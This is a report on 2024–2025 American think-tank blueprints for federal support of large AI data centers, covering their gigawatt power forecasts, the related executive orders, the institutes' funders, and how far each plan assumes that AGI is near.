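# Think-tank blueprints for US AI infrastructure and their assumptions about AGI

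## The proposals, their authors and the federal orders

In 2024 and 2025, several American think tanks published plans for the federal government to speed up construction of very large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Between them, they proposed offering AI companies federal land, public loans, faster permits and priority for scarce power equipment, and some wanted the companies to strengthen their security against foreign spies in return. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the same subject in January 2025 (EO 14141), and President Donald Trump signed another in July 2025 (EO 14318). Trump's order revoked Biden's, but both opened federal land to data centers and aimed to speed up permits.

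### Clusters, gigawatts and AGI

The largest of the proposed facilities are training clusters. A training cluster is the whole set of networked AI chips that a company uses to train a model. The chips sit in servers, eight to a server, and a data center is a building that supplies the servers with power, cooling and an internet connection. A cluster can fill one data center or span several. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, described these parts on a podcast of the legal site Lawfare (Frazier, Fist and colleagues, 2025, *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*).

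Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, works best close to existing telecommunications lines because users want quick answers. A training cluster can be built almost anywhere with enough electricity, so planners can consider remote federal land.

The industry rates data centers by the power they draw, now measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Fist estimated that a server of eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on 25,000 chips, or a little over 3,000 servers. At Fist's figure, they would draw about 31 MW, close to the 30 MW that the Institute for Progress gives. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers, as a group, doubled roughly every 13 months between 2019 and 2025. The highest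 power requirement for a single machine rose from 13 MW in January 2019 to an estimated 300 MW in March 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, expects the largest single training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW. The Institute for Progress planned for clusters of 5 GW.

Developers were short of power. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, new sites faced waits of up to seven years for electricity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The largest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already owned. The price of electricity mattered much less than the wait. Fist put electricity at around a tenth of the cost of owning and running a cluster, against 80 percent or more for the hardware.

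Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though authors define it differently. People with short timelines expect AGI, or AI of comparable consequence, within about five years. The expected date affects which power sources can be built in time. The Institute for Progress estimates that next-generation geothermal plants take at least four years to build, small modular reactors at least six, and new transmission lines ten on average. On a short timeline, a small modular reactor ordered today would not be finished before the first AGI.

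Inferring a short AGI timeline from a hurried plan is much harder than the reverse. A planner who expects only heavy demand and strong foreign competition will also want electricity soon, and may well use the same gas turbines and emergency powers. The haste of a plan is therefore weak evidence of what its authors believed about AGI, and their explicit statements are better evidence.

### What a president can order

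A think tank is a research organization, usually a nonprofit, that tries to persuade the people with authority over land, permits and money. It has no such authority itself. Its staff write reports, comment on draft policies, advise agencies and brief members of Congress.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell agencies how, and by what date, to exercise powers that Congress has already given them. A president cannot use one to change a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and any later president can revoke it.

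Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), published in the Federal Register, shows these limits. It directs the Secretary of Defense to lease land on military bases under an existing leasing law. It also directs the Secretary of Commerce to launch a financial support initiative that "could include" loans, grants and tax incentives. But section 10 makes the order subject to existing law and to "the availability of appropriations", so if no current program has money to lend, or no current law allows the tax break, the secretary has to wait for Congress. The same section denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court.

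Much of the argument over the plans concerns two statutes. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before taking them. A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency has found to need no detailed NEPA study. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president finance the production of needed goods and require suppliers to fill defense-related orders first.

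### The institutes and their funders

The Institute for Progress works on science policy, skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. It says it aims for "counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. Its blueprint, the three-part series *Compute in America* (2024), has three stated goals: to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, to power it with next-generation energy, and to develop security technology to protect American AI from theft. Brian Potter, the institute's senior infrastructure fellow, wrote the first part, on the engineering of data centers. Fist, the institute's director of emerging technology policy, and Arnab Datta, its director of infrastructure policy, wrote the other two. Datta also works at Employ America, another policy group.

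On its *Team* page, the Institute for Progress lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its funders and says it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to the institute totaling $9,341,660 over three years. The institute's earlier backers included the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried, and Patrick and John Collison, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* entry as of July 2022.

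The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and took its present name in 2023. It wants closer ties between technologists and policymakers, and it leaves lobbying to a separate legal entity, FAI Action. It published the memo *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* in 2024. Unlike the Institute for Progress, FAI accepts corporate money. Its *About* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among past supporters and event sponsors, as well as energy companies including ExxonMobil, NRG Energy, Southern Company and the reactor developer Oklo. Several of these firms would build the proposed data centers or sell power to them.

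It is hard to judge how much that mattered to the memo, because the list gives no dates or amounts. Preliminary figures in *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026) put revenue for 2025 at about $20 million, with 31 percent from industry and venture capital. But the memo dates from 2024, when revenue was $5 million. The foundation also takes few positions as an institution and lets its staff disagree with one another in public.

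RAND is far larger and is funded mainly by government contracts. Its *How We're Funded* page reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, about 71 percent of it from federal agencies and less than one percent from the private sector. Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim wrote RAND's report *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*. The report extrapolates from recent growth and projects that AI will need 68 GW of power worldwide in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. RAND repeated these figures in its newsletter.

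RAND says that it does not advocate for specific policies, but in practice its work comes close to advocacy. When the government asked for comments on its coming AI Action Plan, Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025) submitted *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*, which set out the federal actions on energy that they considered the highest priority.

CSIS, best known for its work on foreign and defense policy, came to AI infrastructure through electricity. Its October 2024 brief, *Powering the Commanding Heights*, linked growing power demand to chips, AI and other strategic industries. Cy McGeady, Joseph Majkut, Barath Harithas and Karl Smith then wrote the report on the electricity bottleneck, in which they argue that federal permitting should serve "speed-to-power", or how quickly a site can get electricity. Their companion paper, *The AI Power Surge*,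 has generative AI drawing 84 GW from the American grid in 2030 in the most aggressive of three scenarios. RAND's figure of 327 GW is higher partly because it covers the whole world.

These institutes had ties to one another. *The AI Power Surge* takes its rate of improvement in computing per dollar from Fist and Datta. In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a short version of the Institute for Progress plan on rebuilding.tech, Fist refers readers to the RAND report and to a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation. Zachary Graves of that foundation sits on the Institute for Progress's board. Where the plans agree, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent investigations would provide.

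Three of the institutes also share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation lists it under the new name. Its grants to the Institute for Progress were for general support, under a program on innovation policy. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) discloses that it supported RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, but that disclosure doesn't cover the report by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim. Longterm Wiki describes the grantmaker as a major funder of AI safety work. The disclosures don't establish whether its funding influenced the institutes' views on AGI, though RAND says that its donors have no influence over findings.

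### Chronology

Researchers had described the shortage of power before anyone in this group proposed a federal remedy. *Compute at Scale*, a November 2023 study of the data center industry, reported that spare grid capacity was getting hard to find. Ireland, Singapore, Amsterdam and Virginia already could not supply enough power for new projects, and construction there had temporarily paused. It is unclear whether any institute had drawn up a comparable federal plan by then. The Institute for Progress opened its series the following June.

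| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | The Institute for Progress opens *Compute in America*; Potter writes Part I |
| October 2024 | Part II, by Fist and Datta, on the size and power needs of future clusters |
| 17 December 2024 | The Foundation for American Innovation publishes its memo on federal lands |
| 14 January 2025 | Biden signs EO 14141; the Federal Register prints it on 17 January |
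| 28 January 2025 | RAND publishes the report by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim |
| Early 2025, by 4 March | Part III of *Compute in America*, by Fist and Datta, with the policy proposals |
| March 2025 | CSIS publishes the report by McGeady and colleagues |
| 26 March 2025 | RAND publishes its comment for the AI Action Plan |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs EO 14318, which revokes EO 14141; the administration releases the AI Action Plan; the Federal Register prints the order on 28 July |

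The dates limit who could have influenced whom. Of the documents in the table, only the first two parts of *Compute in America* and the memo on federal lands came out before Biden signed his order, and the memo came out just four weeks before. Part III, which has the fullest set of recommendations, came out afterwards. In it, Fist and Datta criticize Biden's order and ask the Trump administration for a new one.

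Biden signed EO 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), six days before leaving office. Trump revoked Biden's broader AI order of October 2023 on his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a reprint of part of the US Code. He left the infrastructure order in force until 23 July.

The administration's reason, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), was that Biden's order would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Biden's statement of policy does require developers to match new AI infrastructure with new, clean sources of electricity.

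EO 14318 was one of three orders that Trump signed alongside the AI Action Plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The plan is a statement of policy that binds nobody outside the government, and agencies need orders, rules or statutes to carry it out.

An order's drafters may have drawn on an earlier proposal or reached the same ideas on their own. A plan that called for speed did not necessarily rest on a forecast of AGI. This report uses the texts, and what the government and the companies did next, to examine how many of the plans rested on an explicit belief that AGI was near and which of their recommendations the government adopted.

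## How the five-gigawatt cluster was calculated

In October 2024, in the second part of *Compute in America*, Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress (IFP) concluded that the United States would probably have to build 5 GW training clusters within five years to stay at the forefront of AI development. The largest clusters then under construction held about 100,000 chips and would draw somewhat more than 100 MW. IFP later proposed Special Compute Zones, regions where federal action would let companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. Much of its plan therefore depends on the 5 GW estimate.

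### From training compute to a million chips

The calculation starts with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. IFP estimated that training compute for the most demanding models had grown about 5x a year over the previous 15 years. Companies kept adding compute because models improved with it, along regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Each year, companies spent two to three times more on hardware than the year before, and each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computation.

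A company can train a model with five times the compute on a cluster less than five times as fast by running the cluster for longer or keeping its chips busier. OpenAI did both for GPT-4, which took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 but was trained on a cluster only 6 times as fast. The run lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the chips reached 33 percent of their theoretical speed instead of 20 percent.

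Fist and Datta then estimated how long compute could keep growing before clusters had to get faster. Perfect use of every chip, which nobody can achieve in practice, would cut the required speed by 2.5x. Longer runs could cut it by another 4.4x, up to a limit of about 14 months per run. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips. Together, the two changes would cut the required speed by 11x. With compute growing 5x a year, that covers ln 11 / ln 5 ≈ 1.5 years of growth. After that, cluster speed has to grow at the same rate as compute.

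This is a good argument that clusters must get faster if compute keeps growing. It doesn't show how much power they will draw, because newer chips do more computation per watt. To estimate power, IFP made further assumptions about the chips and concluded that models released in 2030 would need more than a million of them, drawing about 5 GW in total.

IFP's appendix doesn't support pairing a million chips with 5 GW. It assumes that each GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, draws about 1.02 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server, and it multiplies by 1.3 for cooling and other overhead. A million such chips would draw only 1.3 GW. The pairing is not absurd, though, because newer chips draw more. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which studies the electricity industry, lists a planned OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas,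 with 400,000 newer GPUs and a capacity of 1.2 GW. That is 3 kW per chip, or 3 GW for a million. The extrapolation in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reaches 5 GW in June 2029 with 1.3 million chips.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI plan

The more direct source of the 5 GW figure is a March 2024 report in *The Information* that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer as the fifth phase of their joint construction program. IFP describes the supercomputer as due as soon as 2028 and needing as much as 5 GW. Fist and Datta cite the report at the start of their introduction. They base the size of future clusters on "the plans of U.S. firms" and use the compute trend to check that the plans are plausible.

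The agreement between plans and trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies also know the scaling laws and presumably use them to size their machines. The plan did not last. By August 2025, EPRI noted that Microsoft might have pulled out, and OpenAI had moved the project's name, Stargate, to a $500 billion program of its own. But other companies were by then discussing clusters of the same size. Anthropic predicted that the largest training runs would need 5 GW of networked clusters by 2027, though it gave no concrete plan for building one, and Meta said its Louisiana campus might eventually grow to 5 GW.

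### From compute to power

EPRI and Epoch AI supply the conversion that the 2024 argument lacks:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Each year in recent years, compute has grown about 4x, training runs have become 26 percent longer and chips 40 percent more efficient. The formula gives annual power growth of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27x, close to the 2.2x that EPRI found in the power records of actual training runs.

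They assumed that through 2030 compute would grow 4.2x a year and efficiency 33 to 52 percent a year. The higher efficiency figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which lets a chip do more operations for the same energy. They expected run length to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because many runs already exceeded 100 days and competition rewards companies that release models quickly. They sampled at random from these ranges and found that power would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year, with a central estimate of 2.6x. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, power would reach 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

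Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in the result over five years. The following figures are this report's own calculations and start from 100 MW.

| Growth in power per year | Power after five years | Time to reach 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 1.9 GW | 6.7 years |
| 2.2x | 5.2 GW | 5.0 years |
| 2.6x | 11.9 GW | 4.1 years |

Planners can't learn much from the trend about the size of the largest cluster in 2030, because plausible growth rates give answers that differ sixfold. The date at which clusters reach 5 GW depends much less on the growth rate. Even at 1.8x, they reach that size in late 2031, provided that growth continues.

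By the same formula, 5 GW was a modest forecast. If compute grows 4x a year, 100 MW becomes 6 GW in five years, or 18 GW at IFP's own rate of 5x a year.

The formula treats its three inputs as independent, a weakness that EPRI discusses at some length. If companies cannot keep lengthening their training runs, they might build bigger clusters to compensate, as the forecast assumes, or they might accept slower growth in compute. That assumption is the main reason the forecast exceeds the historical 2.2x, so the lower end of the 4–16 GW range is more credible than the upper. The forecast also does not model limits on power supply, so Epoch AI warned that this much power might not be feasible by 2030.

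RAND had made a similar extrapolation in January 2025. According to RAND's summary, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, training could demand up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 "if current training compute scaling trends persist". That is growth of about 2.8x a year, near the top of the range that EPRI and Epoch AI later gave. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates a yearly doubling of the leading machine's power to 9 GW in June 2030. The paper notes that this matches RAND's estimate, but Pilz was the lead author of both, so the match is not an independent check.

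| Forecast | Published | Largest cluster or training run, 2028 | Largest cluster or training run, 2030 | All AI worldwide, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | October 2024 | – | 5 GW | up to 130 GW more than in 2024 |
| RAND | January 2025 | 1 GW | 8 GW | 327 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | 2 GW | 9 GW | – |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | 1–2 GW | 4–16 GW | more than 100 GW |

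### The worldwide totals

The figures in the last column measure the power that all AI data centers together will need. IFP reached 130 GW by counting chips. It assumed that manufacturers shipped 4.8 million AI chips in 2023 and would ship 50 percent more each year, that owners would retire a quarter of their chips annually, and that the rest would run at 80 percent of full power. By this report's arithmetic, these inputs produce nearly 140 GW, which is close to the published total. They also imply shipments of about 82 million chips in 2030, while IFP's text gives 40 million. Goldman Sachs expected growth of about 20 GW, the lowest of the five estimates that Fist and Datta compare.

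They compared the 130 GW with expected growth of 30 GW in American generation, and concluded that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad. This overstates the American shortfall, because it compares worldwide demand with one country's supply. But if half of the world's new AI capacity went to the United States, as EPRI assumes, the country would still need 65 GW, more than twice the expected growth. For the 30 GW, they cite a government outlook from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

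RAND's 327 GW is harder to defend. In its newsletter, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), RAND projects that AI data centers will add 10 GW in 2025 alone, about doubling the 10.7 GW it estimated for the start of that year. It then projects growth of 69 percent a year from 68 GW in 2027 to 327 GW in 2030. EPRI applied nearly the same rate, 70 percent, to a base of 10 GW for five years and got 140 GW. Most of the gap comes from the faster growth RAND projects up to 2027.

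*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) quotes an International Energy Agency forecast that all the world's data centers would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW. RAND's total of 327 GW for AI alone would average 229 GW if run at 70 percent of capacity. RAND's total is best read as what would happen if chip production grew as fast as it could and companies found buyers and electricity for all the chips.

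### What the calculation needs from AGI

No step in the derivation of the 5 GW figure assumes AGI. The limit on the length of a training run comes from competition and the rate at which chips improve, and converting compute to power is an engineering calculation. Only the growth in compute depends on what people believe about the future of AI, and that step assumes companies will keep paying for the growth.

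A 5 GW machine would be expensive, but the largest cloud companies could afford it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates a hardware cost of about $100 billion, and at the paper's $10 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and their equipment would add another $50 billion. Amazon alone planned capital spending of $100 billion for 2025, according to EPRI, and the four largest cloud companies together planned more than $320 billion. The power forecast is the same whether investors might back such a machine because AGI seems near or because products like coding assistants and chatbots earn enough to justify it. CSIS explained rising demand by investment and chip sales, citing the growth in quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from $5 billion to $35 billion in about three years.

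Hardware costs and power demand have both been roughly doubling every year, which would mean a thousandfold increase in a decade. EPRI and Epoch AI say that compute growth of 4x a year must slow, almost certainly by the 2030s, "absent a drastically transformed economy". AGI might transform the economy that much, and it is hard to think of much else that would. But the 5 GW forecast doesn't extend past 2030, so someone who thinks AGI is decades away can still accept it.

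### Objections

Forecasters have overestimated electricity demand before. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), a Bipartisan Policy Center report funded by NVIDIA, Das, Koomey and Schmidt compared past forecasts with actual generation at 14 utilities and grid operators, which supplied about three-quarters of American electricity, and found that the forecasts were typically too high between 2009 and 2023. The report also describes an earlier scare, when data centers' electricity consumption roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. The industry then turned to efficiency, and consumption hardly grew from 2010 to 2018.

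That pattern has since broken. American data centers used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and more than 200 in 2025, according to *AI for AI* (2026). Das and colleagues used EPRI's highest projection at the time as an extreme case, with data centers using about 8 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. EPRI's newer range is 9 to 17 percent, according to *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026). The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the 8 percent was a share of a total that assumed many more electric cars and heat pumps. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also found that recent estimates tend to be higher than older ones.

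Higher forecasts can still be wrong. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, Stephen Bessasparis, an energy consultant, describes a failed forecast in the Pacific Northwest. Forecasters there had 20 years of good data, more than anyone has on large language models, showing that demand had grown 7 percent a year. They assumed this growth would continue, and the Washington Public Power System started five nuclear plants. Then the energy shocks of the 1970s broke the trend. The utility finished one plant and in 1983 announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion of its bonds.

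Double counting is another source of error. A developer planning one data center may apply to several utilities, and each may include the project in its forecast. Bessasparis writes that AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW when it tightened its application requirements in 2025. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that only a quarter of the power in the giant projects it identified will be actively used. These problems can seriously distort totals based on announcements, but they matter much less for the 5 GW cluster or the 130 GW total, which are calculated from compute and chip shipments, because a company can install a chip in only one place at a time.

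Efficiency gains are one argument against building the big clusters. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, estimates that AI's technical efficiency improves roughly fourfold a year and warns of overbuilding by hundreds of billions of dollars. The best example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model with about 10 percent of the compute that Meta had used for a comparable model and needed around 3 MW.

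The forecasts already allow for better chips, but the power formula has no term for better training methods, which let a company reach the same performance with less compute. EPRI and Epoch AI reply that such methods improved about threefold a year over the past decade while compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Companies used the savings to build more capable models. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment. Das and colleagues are right that cheaper computing need not always increase consumption. Consumption rose in this case because bigger models still performed better, and if that stops, efficiency will start to reduce demand. EPRI and Epoch AI saw little evidence of a plateau in 2025, though they did not rule one out.

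The objection that matters most for policy is that a company doesn't need 5 GW in one place if it can split a training run among five 1 GW sites. Google trained its Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly built clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles. McGeady and colleagues cited distributed training as one reason estimates of AI's power demand vary so widely.

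Fist and Datta accept much of this, and they expected the largest clusters to span several campuses. Distance makes this harder, because the chips must exchange data constantly, a delay at one campus holds up all the others, and the operator has to lay a great deal of fiber between them. EPRI suggests that companies still plan very large single campuses partly because they have not yet run out of sites with good grid connections. The calculation therefore supports a need for 5 GW of connected capacity, but it does not show that a single region must supply all of it, which would be harder for a government to arrange.

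### The largest clusters in late 2026

In early 2025 nobody had publicly reported a data center campus above 1 GW, but by November 2026 there was at least one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the power available to the computing hardware at each site. These estimates leave out cooling. To account for it, Epoch AI by default multiplies them by 1.2 at the biggest cloud companies' sites and by 1.4 elsewhere. The last column below applies those defaults.

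| Site | Owner and main user | Power for computing | Whole site, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the ranking of the three sites is uncertain. But the sites are clearly ahead of most of the forecasts. If its power demand doubled every year, the leading machine in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* would have needed about 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW a year later. RAND did not expect 1 GW at one location until 2028.

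The comparison somewhat favors the sites, because RAND and EPRI were forecasting single training runs and a company rarely gives a whole campus to one run. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Starting from 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would reach roughly 400 to 700 MW in November 2026 at EPRI's growth rates. Any of the three campuses could hold a run of that size, but the capacity figures don't show whether a company has carried one out.

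Computing capacity has grown faster than power. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which measures capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The largest site had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would pass a million in July 2026. That would take fewer than the million chips Fist and Datta forecast for 2030, because one newer chip counts as several H100s.

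Plans with construction under way have proved more reliable than the 5 GW plan of 2024, though they can still be delayed. Abilene was due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026 and is now at about that capacity. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, but it now expects the site to be completed in 2027.

The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is far smaller than 5 GW. It should have 2,263 MW for computing when it is finished in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. The machine that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wanted for 2028 will therefore not exist on time, at least on one site. The forecast for 2030 could still come true. The largest site would have to grow by about 40 percent a year to get from 1.2 GW in November 2026 to 5 GW at the end of 2030,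 far more slowly than the doubling of recent years. The list is also weak evidence against a 5 GW site in 2030, because Epoch AI includes a project only after construction has started, and Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to 946 MW in under two years.

New Carlisle, the first of these gigawatt sites, already had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, a month before Trump signed his order, so the order cannot be the reason it was built.

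## What each proposal assumes about when AGI will arrive

Twelve think-tank documents from 2024 and 2025 are detailed enough to show what they assume about AGI. They argue for federal help with AI data centers or supply the forecasts behind such arguments. None gives a date for AGI in its argument. The Institute for Progress comes closest to a short timeline, but it attributes the boldest predictions to the companies that build AI. Most of the others argue from electricity demand or competition with other countries, and would need little rewriting if they assumed AGI was fifty years away.

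### Sorting the documents

A document qualifies if an American think tank published it between 2023 and 2025 and it proposes federal measures to build AI data centers or to power them. Each one then goes into one of four classes:

- (a) It gives a date or a range of dates for AGI.
- (b) It expects transformative AI within a few years but gives no date.
- (c) It extrapolates computing or power and makes no claim about AGI.
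- (d) It argues only from demand, jobs or competition with China and other countries.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the military balance on the scale of an industrial revolution. Class (b) is needed because a plan can depend on a short timeline without using the word AGI. Authors who do use the word can mean quite different dates by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates demonstrating a capability from deploying it and from the change in society that follows, because the three may come years apart. The classes are therefore based on whether a document states what AI will be able to do and when, whatever term it uses.

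The word "transformative" is a poor guide to when a proposal expects AGI. *The AI Power Surge*, from CSIS, calls generative AI "a transformative technology" in its first paragraph, but the evidence it cites there is the attention and money the technology has attracted.

The sorting covers fourteen documents from eight institutes. The Institute for Progress series and Fist's short version of it count as one document, and the Foundation for American Innovation has its memo on federal lands. RAND has four: the January 2025 report by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim; the comment on the AI Action Plan by Mahmood and colleagues; the working paper on energy competitiveness by Kalra and colleagues; and *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025), a comment to the Department of Energy (DOE). CSIS has three: *The AI Power Surge*; *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, which covers chip supply as well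 as power; and the report by McGeady and colleagues.

The other five come from four institutes. The Bipartisan Policy Center published a guide to demand forecasts by Das and colleagues. *To win the AI race* (2025), from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, argues for developing every kind of energy source. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) in response to a DOE request for information. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which focuses on national security, published two comments on the same day in May 2025. The first, FDD (2025), recommends data centers on DOE land with their own power plants, and the second has the same title as the CNAS paper, *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025).

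Two of the fourteen documents may not count as proposals. The RAND report by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim is mainly a forecast, and its summary, as reproduced by TweakTown, recommends more research in response to permit delays and power shortages. Das and colleagues also wrote mainly about forecasts. Both are included here because they belong to the same policy debate, and because three people who wrote RAND's January report later helped write its comment on the AI Action Plan.

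| Document | Characteristic words | Class | Text behind the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, *Compute in America* | "has the potential to re-shape the global balance of power" | (c), arguably (b) | Overview, Parts II and III, short version |
| CSIS, *The AI Power Surge* | "If genAI facilitates this level of economic transformation" | (c) | Body of the paper |
| RAND, Pilz and colleagues | "if current training compute scaling trends persist" | (c) | Summary |
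| CSIS, *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* | "over 80 GW of new data center demand" | (c) | Passage on chips and energy |
| Foundation for American Innovation | "critical enablers of national competitiveness, security, and innovation" | (d) | Executive summary |
| Mahmood and colleagues | "key to accelerating AI progress and maintaining U.S. competitiveness" | (d) | Abstract |
| Kalra and colleagues | "market and non-market options to increase U.S. competitiveness" | (d) | Opening statement of purpose |
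| McGeady and colleagues | "a new era of electricity demand growth has arrived" | (d) | Analysis of demand and supply, without the recommendations |
| Das and colleagues | "A Guide for the Perplexed" (subtitle) | (d) | Discussion of forecasts |
| Atlantic Council | "The AI race's impact on energy demand is uncertain" | (d) | Introduction |
| FDD, first comment | "safeguard American technological and scientific leadership" | (d) | Opening recommendations |
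| CNAS | "As AI systems grow more powerful" | (d) | Summary |

That puts no proposals in class (a) or (b), four in class (c) and eight in class (d). RAND's comment on DOE land and FDD's second comment are unclassified. RAND's abstract lists the topics on which the authors advise the department, and FDD's introduction describes the expertise behind the comment, but neither gives a reason for building the data centers.

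The two zeros are most secure for the Institute for Progress and *The AI Power Surge*, whose classes are based on almost the whole argument. Most of the other classes are based on a summary or a single part of the text. An author whose plan depended on AGI arriving by a certain year would probably mention it in the summary, but a dated forecast could still appear elsewhere in the document. The most important place one might appear is the half of the CSIS electricity report that contains its recommendations.

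Some of the classifications are debatable. If the Institute for Progress belongs in (b), the counts for (a) through (d) become zero, one, three and eight. CNAS fits (d) better than a shorter timeline. It writes that data centers will become "prime targets for theft and sabotage" as AI grows more powerful, which could hint at a short timeline but would be just as true if AI improved slowly for twenty years. Removing the two documents whose inclusion is doubtful would take one each from (c) and (d) and leave the zero counts unchanged.

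The fourteen proposals are also not an exhaustive list. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the Heritage Foundation, the R Street Institute and Employ America also work on AI or energy, and any of them may have published a plan that qualifies. The count excludes a report from the America First Policy Institute because it may date from 2026, which is outside the period. That report argues that the country should meet demand from AI by building reliable power plants and should reject a "scarcity mindset". The count also excludes the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, which was published in 2026. It argues that data centers are not among the three largest causes of rising electricity demand worldwide.

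### The borderline case

Fist and Datta never use the terms AGI or superintelligence in the two parts of *Compute in America* that they wrote. Part II gives many dates, but they concern the size of clusters and the power they will need. IFP is cautious even about the military importance of AI, writing in the summary of Part II that the best models will become priority targets for theft *if* they become sensitive national security assets.

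In Part III, the Institute for Progress makes the bolder claim that the technology American companies are developing "has the potential to re-shape the global balance of power", and says the government should protect it from the most capable state-backed hackers. The quoted sentence gives no date, but it refers to technology already under development, so a reader could reasonably take it to mean soon.

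Fist and Datta's examples of AI in defense are quite ordinary. One is a logistics program from 1991 that, within four years, had saved enough money to cover three decades of military AI research. They also cite navigation for autonomous vehicles, software that sorts battlefield data, and a version of Meta's Llama model for military planners. They use these examples to justify emergency powers under the Defense Production Act, so the legal argument for those powers doesn't depend on AGI.

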